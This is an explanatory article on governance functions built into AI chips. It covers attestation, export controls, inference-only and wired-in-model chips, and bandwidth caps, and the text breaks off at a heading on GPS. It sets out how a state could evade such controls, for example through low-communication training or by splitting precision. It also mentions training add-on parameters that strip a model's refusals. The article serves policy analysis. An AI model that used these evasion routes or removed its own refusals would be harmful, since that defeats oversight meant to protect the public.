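# Governance functions built into specialised AI chips

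## What AI chips are and how a rule could be built into one

A governance function in an AI chip is a feature of the processor, or of the sealed housing around it, that reports, proves or restricts what the processor does to help enforce a rule. Researchers call these features hardware-enabled mechanisms. The rule might come from a national export law, a treaty that caps the size of AI projects, or a manufacturer's terms of sale. Phones and servers already contain some of the necessary technology, but many of the more ambitious proposals exist only on paper. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced chips exported from the country to have one of these functions, a check on the chip's location.

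All of this depends on a peculiarity of modern AI, which is that it runs badly on ordinary processors.

### Processors for AI

The main processor in a laptop is a central processing unit (CPU), which works through a sequence of varied instructions and can run any program. A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video game graphics, but programmers can use them for many other tasks. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is designed for a narrow set of tasks and does other things poorly or not at all. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium are ASICs for AI. Other ASICs mine bitcoin or route network traffic.

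*AI Chips*, a 2020 report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the label "AI chips" for GPUs, AI-specific ASICs and field-programmable gate arrays (chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after purchase). All three gain speed on AI calculations by giving up speed on everything else.

This trade-off is worthwhile because AI arithmetic is repetitive. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called parameters, and running it mostly means multiplying tables of numbers. Multiplying one 1,000-by-1,000 table by another takes a billion multiplications and nearly as many additions. The result has a million entries, and a chip can calculate each one without waiting for the others. A CPU calculates them in small batches, whereas a GPU or TPU calculates thousands at once.

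Designers also reduce numerical precision. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so a chip can store a number in 8 bits, which allow 256 different values, whereas scientific software typically uses 32 or 64. Shorter numbers need fewer transistors per multiplication, and halving their length usually doubles a chip's peak speed. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's public database of AI chips, measures computing power in 8-bit operations because the major AI companies now widely use such formats.

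Memory also limits how fast an AI chip can work. Google's Ironwood TPU performs 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second and reads 7.37 trillion bytes a second from its memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). That works out to about 626 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A calculation that used each byte only once or twice would leave the arithmetic units idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Designers therefore stack fast memory beside the processor and arrange the circuits to reuse each number many times.

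CSET estimated the combined advantage over CPUs at tens to thousands of times, and estimated that a thousandfold gain equals 26 years of CPU improvement at the historical pace. This advantage is also why a frontier AI company could not escape a rule on AI chips by buying ordinary ones, because the cost of buying enough of them would be ruinous.

How many chips a project needs depends on the stage of the work. In training, the model processes examples, and the software measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters slightly, repeating the cycle an enormous number of times. The chips must exchange these adjustments constantly, so the links between them matter almost as much as the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs as an example of what a leading developer uses. Inference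 runs the finished model without adjusting its parameters. A single answer takes far less computation than training, and a small model fits on one chip inside a phone or a drone. A rule about training therefore concerns a limited number of very large buildings, while a rule about inference may concern a chip in every drone.

### Where a function can sit

If a regulator wants a chip to stop after a fixed amount of computation, engineers could put that rule in any of four places. The place they choose determines who can remove it later.

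A rule would be easiest to build into ordinary software. A few lines in the program that controls the chip would be enough, and adding them would cost almost nothing. But the owner runs the computer and can delete those lines in minutes.

Firmware is low-level software stored on the device. Chip makers commonly use a secret key to give it a digital signature, which the chip checks against a matching public key before loading the firmware. If the owner changes even one character, the check fails. The maker can still change the rule by issuing a new signed version, but so can anyone who obtains the maker's key or can give the maker orders.

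Fuses and read-only memory sit below the firmware. A factory can burn microscopic fuses in a finished chip, each of which permanently records one bit. The pattern can differ from chip to chip, so fuses can record a serial number, a secret key or a disabled feature. The factory prints the contents of mask read-only memory into the chip's layers, and they are identical in every copy. Updates cannot change what the factory has recorded in either. Both have little space, so they tend to hold keys and short start-up programs rather than long sets of rules. The public key for checking firmware typically depends on this layer, which makes the layer the root of trust for the software above it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that keeps the keys for checking licences in mask read-only memory.

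A rule is hardest to change when it is built into the chip's logic, the arrangement of its transistors. A designer can leave out a connection that a forbidden task would need. Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which can shut off circuitry that the chip needs to work. To remove such a rule, the owner would have to physically alter the silicon, and the maker would have to design and manufacture a new chip. So if the regulator picks the wrong threshold, or a sensible threshold becomes outdated, the error stays in every chip already sold.

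Serious proposals tend to combine the layers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes putting a second processor, called the "guarantee processor", with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The enclosure is hardware, but the rules are in the second processor's firmware, so they can be revised.

### Three jobs: report, prove, restrict

Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by what they do into monitoring (reporting), verification (proving) and enforcement (restricting).

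The same component can be used to report, to prove or to restrict. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that track its floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit of AI computation), memory accesses and power use. If the owner's software reads the FLOP counter and sends the figure to a regulator, the function is reporting, and the regulator has to take the owner's word that nobody edited the figure on the way. If the chip signs the figure with a key that the owner cannot reach, the function is proof, because the regulator can check the figure without trusting the owner. Engineers call the signed statement an attestation. If a circuit halts the chip once the count passes a limit, the function is restriction, and it works whether or not anyone is watching.

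An owner who defeats a reporting function sends a false number, which other evidence such as electricity bills might expose, whereas defeating a restriction gives the owner an unrestricted chip. Restrictions also endanger honest owners in a way that reporting does not, because an outsider who gains control of a restriction can shut down their machines.

A function's location also limits which jobs it can do well. Engineers added the H100's counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore judges them the weakest basis for metering against someone determined to cheat, but good enough for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate.

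### From weapons inspections to data centres

The idea of using chips to check on AI comes partly from arms control. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) asked how an inspector could confirm that a military drone does not let AI decide when to fire. Reading all of the drone's software would expose its owner's secrets, and much of the code might be unintelligible. He suggested a simpler method, which was to inspect the hardware. If the subsystem that releases weapons contains no AI chip and is not connected to any subsystem that has one, AI probably does not control it.

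This method works only if military AI needs chips that an inspector can recognise. Mittelsteadt expected it would, citing a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that within five years 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems would be ASICs. He acknowledged that CPUs can run AI slowly, which may be fast enough for a small drone, and that inspectors would need agreed features for telling AI chips from others. He thought the method was best used as a first pass before closer scrutiny.

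The 70 per cent forecast in McKinsey's *Artificial-intelligence hardware* was narrower than Mittelsteadt's wording. It covered only inference on "edge" devices, meaning those outside data centres, by 2025. For data centres, the firm expected ASICs to take 40 per cent of inference and about half of training. Drones are edge devices, so the figure suited Mittelsteadt's purpose.

McKinsey's forecast has partly come true. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* reports Epoch AI's estimates of the AI computing power that the major chip designers shipped from April to June 2026. By these estimates, ASICs from Google (25.4 per cent) and Amazon (4.6 per cent) made up 30 per cent of the total, while Nvidia and AMD, which sell mainly GPUs, accounted for 62.5 and 4.1 per cent. Tom's Hardware cites a projection that servers with ASICs will make up 27.8 per cent of AI server shipments in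 2026. ASICs have therefore gained ground in data centres more slowly than McKinsey expected, and GPUs still provide about two-thirds of the computing power shipped. Neither count covers the chips in drones and cars, so the 70 per cent figure remains untested. The continued use of GPUs makes an inspector's job harder, because GPUs have far more innocent uses than TPUs.

A deeper difficulty is that an inspection is out of date as soon as it ends. Mittelsteadt pointed out that a state could add AI to a system by changing its code as soon as the inspectors had gone. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) added in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that updating software is far quicker than building another missile. They considered devices that would monitor the software continuously and alert inspectors to any change, but worried that a routine update on the eve of a conflict could look like a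 breach of the treaty. They suggested instead fixing the compliant code in read-only memory or in ASICs, but gave the idea little more than a sentence and no design. Under this proposal the chip would hold the rule itself, rather than serving as a clue to what a machine can do, as it does for Mittelsteadt's inspector.

Aarne, Fist and Withers extended the idea from weapons to data centres in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They began with US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. In their view, controls broad enough to work hurt American firms and alienate partner countries, and smugglers get around them anyway. They proposed enforcing the policy through a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware was genuine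 and up to date and, where the rules required it, that the chip held a current operating licence. A chip that failed a required check would not run. A government could then change a rule by issuing an update.

The proposal excludes secret monitoring and back doors. The chip's owner would prove particular claims, such as how much computation a training run had used, without handing over the underlying data.

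The best evidence that a rule could be built into a chip is that much of the machinery already exists. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many online games rely on a security chip to stop cheating. These examples show that such functions work at scale against ordinary users, but not that they would withstand a government with a laboratory and many chips to practise on. CNAS conceded that commercial versions generally lack defences against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate protection. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, expert estimates for a version that rival states could use on each other range from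 two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

### Why regulators look to chips

A thief can make unlimited copies of a stolen algorithm or data set, but not of a chip. Ansari lists three properties that make computing power attractive to regulators: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can withhold chips from buyers, and engineers can count the operations that chips perform. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023 were high-end data-centre AI chips, so a rule about them would not affect phones or washing machines.

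Outsiders can already estimate roughly how many AI chips exist. Epoch AI bases its estimates on company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, and most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. The estimates are good enough for following the industry but far too imprecise to reveal that 10,000 chips have gone missing.

The strongest attraction is that a government would have to deal with only a few companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands hold 90 per cent of the market for chip-making equipment, according to Lamberth and Scharre. The move towards ASICs has reduced this concentration only in who designs the chips. A few years ago, a rule that bound Nvidia would have covered most of the world's AI chips.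 Now Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are investing in their own chips, and each would have to add the function to its designs. But TSMC manufactures for all five, and Tom's Hardware reports that two American firms, Broadcom and Marvell, control roughly 95 per cent of the business of helping such companies design their chips.

It is uncertain how long this will last. Lamberth and Scharre noted that China and the United States both subsidise domestic factories, and that export controls reward equipment makers who design American technology out of their products. China's Huawei, with 3.2 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's count for spring 2026, has no obvious reason to build in a rule written by the US government. Better algorithms also weaken the scheme. From 2012 to 2021, the computation needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine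 months, a total reduction by a factor of about 4,000. At a similar rate, an existing stock of chips without the function would become more useful every year, even if it didn't grow.

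## Chips that can do only some tasks

The simplest built-in rule would be a limit on what the chip can do. For example, a chip could run finished AI models well but be unable to usefully train new ones. Its owner would have no usage counter or licence to fake, so a regulator could mostly leave it alone.

Chips that can run AI models but not train them would suit a treaty that aimed to stop AI from advancing while letting people keep the AI they have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) includes a draft of such a treaty. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Monitoring would start with inspectors checking in person whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Any site with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s would have to accept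 these inspections. Mechanisms on the chips would take over part of the work once engineers had developed them. Chips that could not train models would need very little of this monitoring.

### What training adds to inference

A neural network does its multiplications in layers, one after another. During inference, the chip can discard most of the intermediate results as it goes, but during training it must keep them so that it can work backwards from the error at the end. This backward pass, called backpropagation, calculates each parameter's gradient, a number showing which way and how strongly to adjust that parameter. The backward pass takes two multiplications for every one in the forward pass, so training on a page of text takes about three times as much computation as running inference on it.

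Training and inference differ more in how much memory they need. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 200 GB, and inference needs little else besides some working space. A common training recipe stores 16 bytes per parameter: the parameter, its gradient, a more precise copy of the parameter, and two running averages that smooth the adjustments. For the same model, that comes to 1,600 GB, not counting intermediate results.

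Training does not require a special circuit that a designer could leave out, because the backward multiplications are the same kind of arithmetic as the forward ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered blocking backpropagation in software instead. They rated the feasibility as low and guessed that it would take 2 to 15 years of work, if it is possible at all. A regulator would have to replace the software that AI developers use with approved libraries and stop them from writing anything outside those libraries.

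Scher and Thiergart also describe custom networking equipment meant to prevent training. If an operator declares that one group of chips holds a model's early layers and a second group holds the later ones, the equipment could let data flow only from the first group to the second. Training also requires gradients to flow from the later layers back to the early ones. Scher and Thiergart could not say how easily an operator might get around this restriction. The equipment would still need a return path with very little bandwidth, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and must send each new token back to the first layer before writing the next.

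A designer who wants a chip to be bad at training can use only cruder methods, such as giving it too little memory, parameters that cannot be rewritten, or links to other chips that are too slow.

### Chips sold for inference

Companies already sell chips for inference, and these differ a good deal in what they have given up.

Amazon's Inferentia is the least restricted of these chips. Amazon sells it for inference and has a separate line, Trainium, for training, but Scher and Thiergart cite a blog post whose author trained a model on Inferentia without much effort. Google promoted its Ironwood TPU as a chip for the age of inference, but Ironwood also trains models, and Google links up to 9,216 of the chips into one system. For both chips, the "inference" label describes the intended customers more than any technical limit.

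Groq, an American designer, went further with its first chip, which has no stacked memory beside the processor and keeps everything in about 230 MB of very fast memory on the chip itself. The 100-billion-parameter model, compressed to 1 byte per parameter, would fill about 435 of these chips. The 1,600 GB needed to train it would fill nearly 7,000. The cost of that many chips is a real obstacle, but a government might pay it.

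Etched, another American firm, announced a chip called Sohu that runs only transformers, the family of neural networks behind today's language models. This restriction on architecture does not help regulators much, because most of the models that worry them are transformers.

Scher and Thiergart concluded that existing inference chips are not credible evidence that nobody is training models on them. They said some may already be too inflexible for training, for example in the order in which they carry out operations, but warned that a state could put substantial effort into working around these limits. They thought manufacturers could design chips bad enough at training to serve as credible evidence in one to four years.

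Makers of inference chips leave out whatever their customers will not pay for, so any weakness at training is a by-product of saving money. If next year's models need more memory for inference, manufacturers will add it, and the chips will also become better at training, even if nobody intended that. A regulator would have to specify the weakness, test for it, and persuade manufacturers to keep it when it cost them sales.

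### Chips with one model wired in

The most specialised AI chip possible has a particular model's parameters built into its wiring when the factory prints the chip's layers. The main reason to do this is to save the time and energy that other chips use to fetch parameters from memory. The Canadian start-up Taalas has built such a chip for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta.

For a regulator, a chip with a model printed into it at the factory comes closest to Lamberth and Scharre's suggestion that compliant code could sit in read-only memory. The owner cannot load a different model, and training cannot change the main parameters because no operation on the chip can rewrite them. An inspector who knew which model was printed on the chip would know roughly what it could do for the rest of its life.

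The restriction is incomplete because Taalas left room for small sets of additional parameters that adjust the model's behaviour. Customers want these so they can adapt the model to their own work. However, someone could also use another machine to train parameters that remove the model's refusal to help with dangerous requests, then load them onto the chip.

A wired-in model also cannot be withdrawn or repaired. If researchers discovered a year after manufacture that it gave usable instructions for making a weapon, every copy would keep doing so until somebody collected the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a software equivalent that avoids this problem. An international authority would certify specific combinations, such as a named model on a named type of server, and chips would run only certified code. The authority could later revoke a model's certification. But this system needs secure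 hardware that they estimate is two to five years away, whereas a wired-in model's main parameters need no protection against software attacks.

The rapid improvement of models is another problem for this approach. A chip takes months to manufacture, so the model built into it is already somewhat outdated when it arrives. Buyers might accept this in a toy or a hearing aid, but the leading AI companies, which a treaty on training would be aimed at, probably would not accept it for their main products.

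### Limits on precision and speed

A designer could instead limit a chip to low-precision numbers. Engineers long assumed that training needed higher precision than inference, because many adjustments to parameters are so small that a coarse format rounds them to zero. On that assumption, a chip with only 8-bit arithmetic could run models but not train them.

Training no longer always requires high-precision numbers. Scher and Thiergart note that Inflection AI was already using an 8-bit format to train a large language model in 2023, and they consider precision an unreliable way to tell training from inference. Developers have since trained models partly in 4-bit formats. A determined owner could also use software to build precise numbers from less precise ones. If each 16-bit number is split into two 8-bit halves, one multiplication becomes four smaller ones, plus some additions. That part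 of the work would run about four times slower, but a state could make up for this by using more chips.

Developers can get around a simple limit on chip speed by using more chips. If every chip ran at half the speed, a developer would need twice as many for the same project. This is a known weakness of export controls, which define restricted chips partly by their performance. Ansari notes that the controls give the government no way to detect buyers who combine large numbers of slower, unrestricted chips.

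Combining chips only works if they can exchange data quickly, however. That is why the more serious proposals concern the links between chips.

### Fixed sets and bandwidth caps

Developers usually train a large model by giving different batches of text to different groups of chips, often called pods. Each pod holds a copy of the model and calculates gradients from its own batch. The pods then average their gradients, so that all the copies change in the same way, and start the next batch. Inference has no such step, because a pod can answer one person's question without exchanging data with the pods answering other people.

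When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its export controls on AI chips in October 2023, it asked for comments on a scheme in which chips would come in sets. Each chip would use a cryptographic signature to identify itself to the others in its set, and a tamper-proof root of trust on the chip would hold the private key. The aim was to prevent the training of large models while still permitting the training of small and medium ones. BIS asked what such chips would cost, how long they would take to develop and whether anyone would want them. It also invited proposals to exempt chips from the controls if their limits were effective. According to Ansari, the version under discussion would have limited communication outside a pre-authorised pod to less than 1 GB/s.

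Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed the idea under the name "Fixed Set". A chip would communicate at full speed with a limited number of chosen chips and slowly with all others. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* includes fixed sets and bandwidth bottlenecks among the features that could qualify a chip for export. O'Gara and colleagues say that controlling a chip's connections could also help protect a model's parameters from theft.

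A cap would slow training by making each step wait longer for gradients to be sent. The gradients of the 100-billion-parameter model, at 2 bytes each, amount to 200 GB. A pod can send them in 0.2 seconds at 900 GB/s, about the speed of the links inside a modern AI server, but needs 200 seconds at 1 GB/s. If each training step takes six seconds to compute, the fast link adds almost no time, while the slow one lengthens the step to 206 seconds. A three-month training run would then take more than eight years.

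Scher and Thiergart did a similar calculation for a real model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on pods of 128 H100s. The gradients came to about 810 GB for each 6.2-second step, so each pod would have to send and receive 131 GB/s. They estimated inference traffic from Meta's published speeds, which imply that a pod of 128 chips reads about 40,000 tokens a second. A token takes at most 17 bits to transmit, so the pod needs about 85 KB/s. Training therefore needs 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference, which leaves a wide range in which to set a limit.

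A cap of 1 GB/s makes poor use of that room. If it applied to each chip separately, as Ansari's wording suggests, the 128 chips in a pod could divide the gradients among them and together send 128 GB/s, almost exactly what Llama's training required. The 200 GB in the simpler example would then leave the pod in 1.6 seconds instead of 200. To work as intended, the cap would have to cover the whole pod or be far lower.

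An earlier rule had already shown the risk of a generous limit. The first version of the US controls, in October 2022, restricted fast chips only if they also had fast links, and Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, for the Chinese market. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, one of the strongest of its time, on 2,048 H800s. By then, according to the National Law Review, the October 2023 rule had removed "interconnect bandwidth" from the definition of a restricted chip. Yet in the same document, BIS asked about limits on bandwidth.

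A Fixed Set also does not limit training inside the set. At 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, 128 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in under eight months. That is the ceiling in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, so a single permitted pod could reach it without exchanging data with any other pod. At 40 per cent of their top 8-bit speed, 128 of Google's newer Ironwood chips would reach it in about seven weeks. A limit on the number of chips therefore becomes looser with each generation unless somebody reduces the number.

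### Training with less communication

A bandwidth cap relies on pods having to exchange gradients at every step, and researchers have been testing how far training can avoid these exchanges.

In one method, DiLoCo, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The pods then average the changes in their parameters. The message is as large as before, but pods send it far less often. In the example above, if the pods synchronised every 100 steps at 1 GB/s, they would spend 200 seconds sending after every 600 seconds of computing, or 2 seconds per step. Training would take a third longer instead of 34 times as long. If the pods kept computing while they sent, most of that delay would disappear.

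Researchers can also shrink each message. CocktailSGD sends only some of the gradients, at reduced precision. Scher and Thiergart report that it cut the volume by a factor of 117 without harming the result, but they warn that this was in fine-tuning, the adjustment of an already trained model. Multiplying the savings from the two methods gives a combined saving of about 10,000-fold, which they caution is only a rough estimate.

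The table below applies these savings to the 200 GB of gradients. Each entry is the average sending time per training step for a pod with a single link of the given speed.

| Speed of the link | Synchronising every step | Every 100 steps | Every 100 steps, compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 GB/s | 0.2 seconds | 0.002 seconds | 0.00002 seconds |
| 1 GB/s | 200 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
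| 125 KB/s | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours | 2.7 minutes |

The last row is the limit that Scher and Thiergart suggest as an illustration, 125 KB/s (1 megabit a second) for a whole pod. They assumed that a cheater could use both methods, which would cut Llama's requirement from 131 GB/s to about 13 MB/s. The suggested limit is about 100 times lower than that, so it would still make training about 100 times slower, while leaving enough bandwidth for the 85 KB/s that inference needs.

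They also checked a setup in which each pod holds a few layers of the model and passes intermediate results to the next pod. This involves much less traffic than exchanging gradients. In their example, a cheat with 128 pods chooses a model that passes unusually few numbers between layers, only 5,000 per token. At 16 bits per number, the link would carry about 12 tokens a second. Training on a trillion tokens, a modest amount by current standards, would take more than 2,000 years.

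Under a limit this strict, loading Llama into a pod's memory would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that opens a fast connection periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden connections. A radio link at 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone, would be enough for a pod to join a secret training run, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

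How well low-communication training works for the largest models is still uncertain. The first DiLoCo experiments matched ordinary training while exchanging data only every 500 steps, but the model had only 150 million parameters. A follow-up with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than ordinary training when exchanges came every 125 steps, and worse still when they came every 500. A third group reached 7 billion parameters, although Scher and Thiergart thought its comparison with ordinary training was incomplete. By April 2026, when Ansari surveyed the field, start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters between continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than the ones a treaty would be meant to stop, but models trained this way are clearly getting larger, and a permanent cap on a chip sold today would have to withstand the training methods of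 2030.

Ansari considers limits on the chip itself speculative but thinks external limits on cluster size are achievable in the near term. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about on-chip limits, which they expect to take three to five years. They too prefer to put the limit in networking equipment, which could be ready in one or two years and would work with existing chips. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out which bandwidth limit would stop frontier training without hampering legitimate scientific computing. The calculation for Llama does not answer this question, because it compares training only with text inference. A cap of 1 megabit a second would hamper a weather simulation spread over thousands of chips at least as much as a secret training run.

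### When inference is part of training

All of these proposals treat training and inference as separate activities, but in current practice they overlap.

Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and for long problems it can take most of the computation. A developer could therefore generate them on chips that are useless for backpropagation and use a much smaller number of ordinary chips to adjust the parameters. A rule that allowed unlimited inference chips would leave a large part of this process unrestricted.

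A bandwidth cap would interfere somewhat more. The attempts travel back to the training chips as text, which the cap has to permit, but the updated parameters have to travel the other way, and at 125 KB/s the 200 GB would take 18.5 days. A cheat could avoid this delay by using the switch that opens every 48 hours, which would let new parameters through along with any other large file. The inference chips would then be working with a model up to two days old, which would make the learning less efficient but would not stop it. The opening is less useful for ordinary training. At six seconds a step, pods that exchanged gradients once every 48 hours would take 28,800 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 that the DiLoCo experiments tested.

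Inference can also make a model more capable without any training, because many current models do better on hard problems when they have more computation to work through them. Ansari lists this among the known loopholes in rules based on training computation, since it moves useful work from training to deployment. A state with a very large stock of inference-only chips could get considerably better performance from its existing model, though it could not train a better model with those chips alone.

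### A limit on one workload: cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to stop customers from using a general-purpose chip for one task, mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In early 2021, miners were buying so many graphics cards that video game players had trouble finding them. Nvidia released a card that detected memory use typical of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half, while games and other programs ran normally. Nvidia said the limit depended on a secure check between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip. It extended the limit to most of its other gaming cards that year.

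Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the mining limit from the first card that had it. Developers of mining software then found ways to recover most of the lost speed, and by the middle of 2022 they could recover all of it. That September, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, so the limit no longer served its purpose.

This precedent is discouraging in one respect, because Nvidia's opponents were hobbyists and small firms with ordinary computers, working for modest profits. A government trying to train a banned model would have far more money and could take the chips apart. Mining was also easy to single out for restriction, because every Ethereum miner ran the same published algorithm. An AI developer can rearrange a training run in many ways to make it look like something else.

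Nvidia had only commercial reasons to defend its limit on cryptocurrency mining, which relied on software and firmware to recognise the forbidden task. A software update could not have given the cards more memory or faster links, so the attack that worked on the mining limiter would fail against a chip that physically lacked the hardware AI training requires.

### Permanence and correction

A physical limit is as hard to correct as it is to remove, and regulators have good reason to expect to need corrections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their treaty draft that nobody knows how much training computation produces a dangerous model, and the draft allows for changes to its thresholds after the treaty takes effect. Better algorithms will also make it possible to train more capable models with 10^24 FLOP each year. Officials can quickly rewrite a threshold in a treaty, but if they had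 built it into hardware as a set of 128 chips permanently linked only to one another, they would have to wait for the world to replace its chips.

A fixed limit can turn out too strict as well as too loose. A pod of 128 chips is ample for Llama 3.1 405B, which at 16-bit precision needs slightly more memory than eight H100s have. But a future model that was legal to use might need 300 chips, and owners of fixed 128-chip pods could not run it efficiently. A rule that no longer served its purpose would have made their expensive machines obsolete.

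Scher and Thiergart see the same trade-off in networking equipment, where they consider flexibility both a benefit and a defect. Operators could replace the slow connections if researchers found a way to train large models safely, and a government would find it easier to sign a treaty that it could leave. But a government could also change its mind, as the United States did when it withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, and then reconnect its pods and start training. They write that limits that had to last for decades would need to be more permanent than networking equipment. Even then, a state with decades to prepare could build its own unrestricted chips.

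CNAS proposed updatable rules, like those on a guarantee processor, that would let a government tighten a cap on bandwidth as training methods improved. But the update system would need to be protected.

A permanent bandwidth cap is especially risky because low-communication training, which works over slow links, is an active field of research, and AI systems can now do some of that research themselves. Scher and Thiergart warned of this in 2024, giving the example of a state that used AI to find ways around bandwidth limits. The draft treaty would restrict research that endangers its verification methods, and work on low-communication training is an obvious candidate for restriction. A cap built into the chip would then work only as long as the ban on pursuing and publishing that research held, and compliance with such a ban is much harder to inspect than cabling.

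## Proving what a chip is and where it is

An export licence usually depends on the buyer and the country. The same GPU can be legal in Singapore and illegal in Shanghai, but a fixed limit in its circuits would apply equally in both places. To enforce such a rule remotely, a regulator has to identify the chip and locate it. Chip makers already have a mature method for identifying chips. Locating them is harder, and the most promising method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

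### How a chip proves its identity

Suppose a regulator in Washington wants to confirm that a server in Malaysia contains a genuine Nvidia GPU with unaltered firmware. The owner controls the server and could make it report any serial number, so the regulator needs evidence that the owner cannot forge.

In the factory, Nvidia burns a secret into the fuses of each GPU, which gives the chip its own private key for signing messages. Nvidia also issues a signed certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, describes a chain of five certificates, with Nvidia's root certificate at the top and two from the chip at the bottom.

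When the GPU starts, it checks its firmware's signature and calculates a short fingerprint of its contents, called a measurement. It then combines certain measurements with its fused secret to produce another private key, the attestation key. Altering the firmware used for those measurements would change the attestation key, so the altered version could not sign with the old one.

The regulator's server sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before. The GPU combines this number with its measurements, signs the result with the attestation key and sends it back. Because each challenge is new, the owner cannot record a good reply and replay it after installing different firmware.

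To check the reply, the regulator's software follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and confirms the signature and the random number. It then compares the measurements with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware. Nvidia runs an online service that makes this comparison and returns a pass or fail.

Passing the check shows that a chip with a key certified by Nvidia produced its answer after the challenge was sent, and that its firmware matched a version Nvidia had released. This is good evidence against counterfeit chips and altered firmware. It depends on trusting Nvidia, since anyone with the company's root key could certify a fake chip. It also depends on the chip's own key staying secret, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker with physical access might extract it.

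The reply does not show who is using the chip or for what purpose. It also does not show where the chip is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. GPUs in Shanghai and Malaysia would produce equally valid signatures. Nor does a passed check reveal anything about chips that never reply. If a company buys 1,000 GPUs and sells 400 of them to a smuggler, the remaining 600 will pass every check. The regulator would notice only if it had a list of all 1,000. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Brass and Aarne therefore suggested combining location checks with a central registry of chips.

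### Confidential computing, from one chip to a rack

Nvidia built attestation into its AI chips for customers, not regulators. A hospital that rents GPUs from a cloud company may not want the cloud company to read its patients' records. Confidential computing keeps the data inside a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read, and encrypts whatever leaves it. Before sending anything, the hospital asks for an attestation to check that the protected area is real.

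Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the H100. Data reaches a GPU through the CPU, so the CPU needs a protected area too. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) lists the AMD and Intel technologies that provide one. The CPU and GPU encrypt the traffic between them, which the software that manages the server could otherwise access.

Large models run on many GPUs at once, so the links between the GPUs also need protection. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), systems built on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, also encrypt traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. A remote customer checks signed reports from both the CPU and the GPU, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the whole chain of evidence passes.

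The current generation, Vera Rubin, extends this protection to a full rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain that covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them, at up to 98 per cent of the speed of an unprotected system. Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale protected environment. This could also help with location. The GPUs in a rack are within a few metres of each other, so if the attestation also showed which chips shared a rack, a regulator could locate all 72 by locating one.

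### Why GPS is unsuitable

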